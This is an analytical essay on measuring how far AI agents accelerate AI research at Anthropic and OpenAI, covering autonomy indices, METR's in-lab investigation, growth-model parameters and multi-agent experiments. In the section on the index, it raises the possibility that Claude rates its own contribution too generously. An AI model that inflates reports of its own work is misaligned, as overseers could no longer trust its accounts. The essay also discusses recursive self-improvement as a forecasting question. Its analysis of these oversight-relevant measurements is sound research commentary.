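Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents at a time did research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development comes from an index based on an Epoch AI scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. AI does large parts of a task under close human direction at AL3, and completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises at AL4, the "leads" level. Less than 1 percent of the work was at AL4 in February. By August, more than 90 percent was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

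Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 five days after publishing these figures. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes it as "far from substituting" for the company's researchers and engineers. The card also reports that internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development that Anthropic can attribute to AI.

Both statements can be true, because the index describes who does the work and the card describes how fast the models improve. If the 26 percent that Claude leads took no human time at all and nothing else changed, people would still have 74 percent of the work left. They would finish it 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The collaborative work also goes faster, but probably by less. The time savings in this example are invented:

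| Kind of work | Human hours without AI | Time still needed | Human hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude leads | 26 | 20% | 5 |
| Claude collaborates | 65 | 75% | 49 |
| Little or no use of Claude | 9 | 100% | 9 |
| Total | 100 | | 63 |

The staff would do about 1.6 times as much work. Progress would speed up by less, because extra research labour has diminishing returns. With the parallel exponent λ at 0.7, progress would be 1.38 times as fast, and with λ at 0.3, only 1.15 times as fast.

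Speeding up some work with AI also creates a backlog at the stages that AI doesn't speed up. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to pursue. An agent that runs the wrong experiment, even in a tenth of the time, adds to the 26 percent without improving the next model.

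The index is hard to check because Anthropic built it from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and notes that no standard method exists. If Claude always rates its own contribution too generously, the index is too high, but its rise since February may still be real. Anthropic has not shown how much faster a team works when its share of AL4 tasks goes up, which a forecaster would need to know to estimate speed from the index.

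An index of work records is still better than asking staff for their impressions. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of how employees used its models. METR reviewed the report in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticized the sample size, the wording and the coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

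### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

METR has since measured the speed-up from outside Anthropic. Before the release of Opus 5.5, it tested the model on five tasks, including a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun. METR had ten business days of access and received no payment, and Anthropic could edit the summary of the findings before METR approved it. Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own. But a test of one model on five tasks can't show how fast a whole company's research is progressing.

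For the other, much deeper investigation, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to METR's report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. They saw data on training runs and computing power, unreleased models' benchmark scores, and the company's forecasts, and interviewed its researchers.

METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. The blogger thezvi gives the interval for the speedup as 1.3 to 3 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors). METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

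This could be consistent with the September system card. If AI accounts for 60 percent of the extra pace, it produced a speed-up of about 1.6, and the rest came from more staff and processors. Anthropic said it had not seen a doubling attributable to AI, and 1.6 is below that. It would also fit thezvi's statement that the card put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. However, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy, METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has already crossed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

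The estimate depends on which models one counts. METR's evidence includes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. thezvi concedes that, with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Including recent internal models makes this harder to argue and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

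A forecast depends on whether progress jumped once or its rate increased. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year. If one unusually good model adds another 15, the index rises by 30 points that year and 15 the next. If the rate itself has doubled, the index rises by 30 points in both years. With only about a year of data since October 2025, the two cases are hard to tell apart.

Later outside tests of public models also suggest fast progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. The tests measure what a model can do, but a company's pace also depends on its staff, processors and organization.

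Readers can't check the November estimate. Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions freely but redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, including an analysis of bottlenecks. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts this drawback and argues that publishing details of the speed-up could help others go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up research but finds it hard to say by how much. He also notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

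METR has the best available estimate of how fast a largely AI-assisted laboratory improves its models, and no simulation can provide a comparable one. But the estimate compares Anthropic with its own past, when the company also had fewer processors and a different staff. Separating the effects of AI assistance, processors and staff takes judgement, and the redactions hide much of what METR based its judgement on.

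### What a doubled pace implies for λ and r

Even an exact doubling of Anthropic's pace would not determine λ. To double its pace, Anthropic would need 2.7 times as much effective research labour if λ is 0.7, and ten times as much if λ is 0.3. So the same doubling could come from agents that are worth 1.7 times the human staff and combine their efforts well, or from agents that are worth nine times the staff and combine their efforts badly. Counting 30,000 agents doesn't determine λ either, because nobody knows how many average researchers they are equal to.

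A doubled pace also doesn't show that progress now accelerates by itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback from better AI to faster research is still too weak for that. The growth equation shows how this can be true even of a company that has just become much faster. While people still do part of the research, doubling software quality doesn't double the effective research labour. Suppose it adds 30 percent. With λ = 0.7, the extra labour raises the pace by a factor of 1.3^0.7, or 1.20. But new ideas have also become harder to find, which with β = 0.5 cuts the pace by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41. Progress therefore slows unless something else makes up the difference.

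With these values, each doubling of software would have to increase research labour by about 64 percent to keep the pace steady. If the increase is smaller, a company can still accelerate for years by hiring people and buying processors. METR's estimate includes any contribution from this hiring and buying, while Cunningham and colleagues ask what the feedback could do without it. The November report is therefore a reason to repeat their calculation with newer figures, but it doesn't refute the calculation.

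### How OpenAI's researchers use their agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This is about the same as one agent per researcher running day and night. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of model output a day at public prices, while the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000.

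Running time measures activity, so it includes hours an agent spends adjusting the same setting over and over. OpenAI therefore also estimated whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged the outcomes and sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

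Researchers decide what to delegate, and they may give agents the tasks most likely to succeed. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, which could well include open-ended questions, where success is hardest to define. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. The figures therefore describe people working with agents, not how a group of agents would do if it had to choose its own experiments.

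The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that the number rose along with the use of Codex, but also that its supply of processors grew a great deal. Separating the effect of agents from that of processors would require comparing two similar groups of researchers with equal processors, only one of which could use agents. OpenAI reports no such trial, and warns that overall progress will probably not rise as fast as these measures.

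It did report the effects of a sudden restriction. On 7 August, OpenAI limited where its new Astra model could run because of early signs of dangerous hacking ability. In the following week, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2 percent. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the loss. By these figures, total use fell by only about 2 percent.

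Researchers at OpenAI evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for processors. This supports Davidson and Houlden's decision to lower λ to account for the shortage of processors, since extra agents would have to wait for the same ones. The support is weak because OpenAI doesn't say how valuable the replacement experiments were. If staff ran them only because the processors were free, few important experiments may have been waiting.

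### Ten thousand agents on one proof

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that around 10,000 agents worked at the same time in the group that produced OpenAI's claimed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem. The long-standing problem is whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, always stay well-behaved.

A proof is a checkable task if it is written in a formal language that a proof checker can verify. If not, other mathematicians have to read it, and they can take months to find a gap in a long argument. A confirmed proof would show that a very large group of agents can take part in finding something new, which rebuilding pandoc in Agensh could not show. But it would not show that the problem needed 10,000 agents. To find out, OpenAI would have to give the same problem to one agent and to a hundred, with enough time for each, and record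 how much the mathematicians helped in each run. Even then, a single success would be a poor basis for estimating λ, because a small group might find the key idea early by luck.

Zarov and colleagues at the company General Reasoning made such comparisons with much smaller teams. They trained a language model to work in organizations where a chief executive agent hires up to eight specialist agents. All the agents in a team earned the same reward, and a deadline made working in parallel worthwhile. On a test of difficult mathematical proofs, the score rose from 23.8 percent with one agent to 39.0 percent with the full organization.

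Much of the organization's benefit came from doing more work rather than from cooperation. When a single agent could write as much text as the whole organization, it achieved about four fifths of the organization's gain across the benchmarks. Eight independent agents, with a step to choose among their answers, reached similar average scores.

The organizations were faster, though. The researchers estimate that they reached about the same score as the single agent in a third of the time. If all nine agents worked throughout, λ is ln 3 / ln 9, or 0.5, and it is higher if an organization used fewer agents. This compares times to a similar score, as an estimate of λ should, but the running times were calculated rather than measured, and the tasks were benchmark questions and knowledge work.

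The benefit depended on training, since two other models each did worse in the same organization than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Most agent teams in earlier experiments used models that had learned to work alone, or at least had not been trained in those particular teams. Their results may therefore understate what a laboratory could achieve by training agents to cooperate. Even after training, organizations did not help on the coding benchmarks.

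### How to test agents' judgement

Researchers could test agents' judgement as well as their engineering by giving them the question of an unpublished paper, so that they can't look up the answer. Reviewers would then read the agents' papers mixed with papers by people who had the same question and the same amount of time, without knowing which were which. The test would also need teams of several sizes, to show whether more agents help. If more agents only produce more finished experiments of doubtful value, people will have to spend more of their time sorting through them, as Anthropic's staff already do with code.
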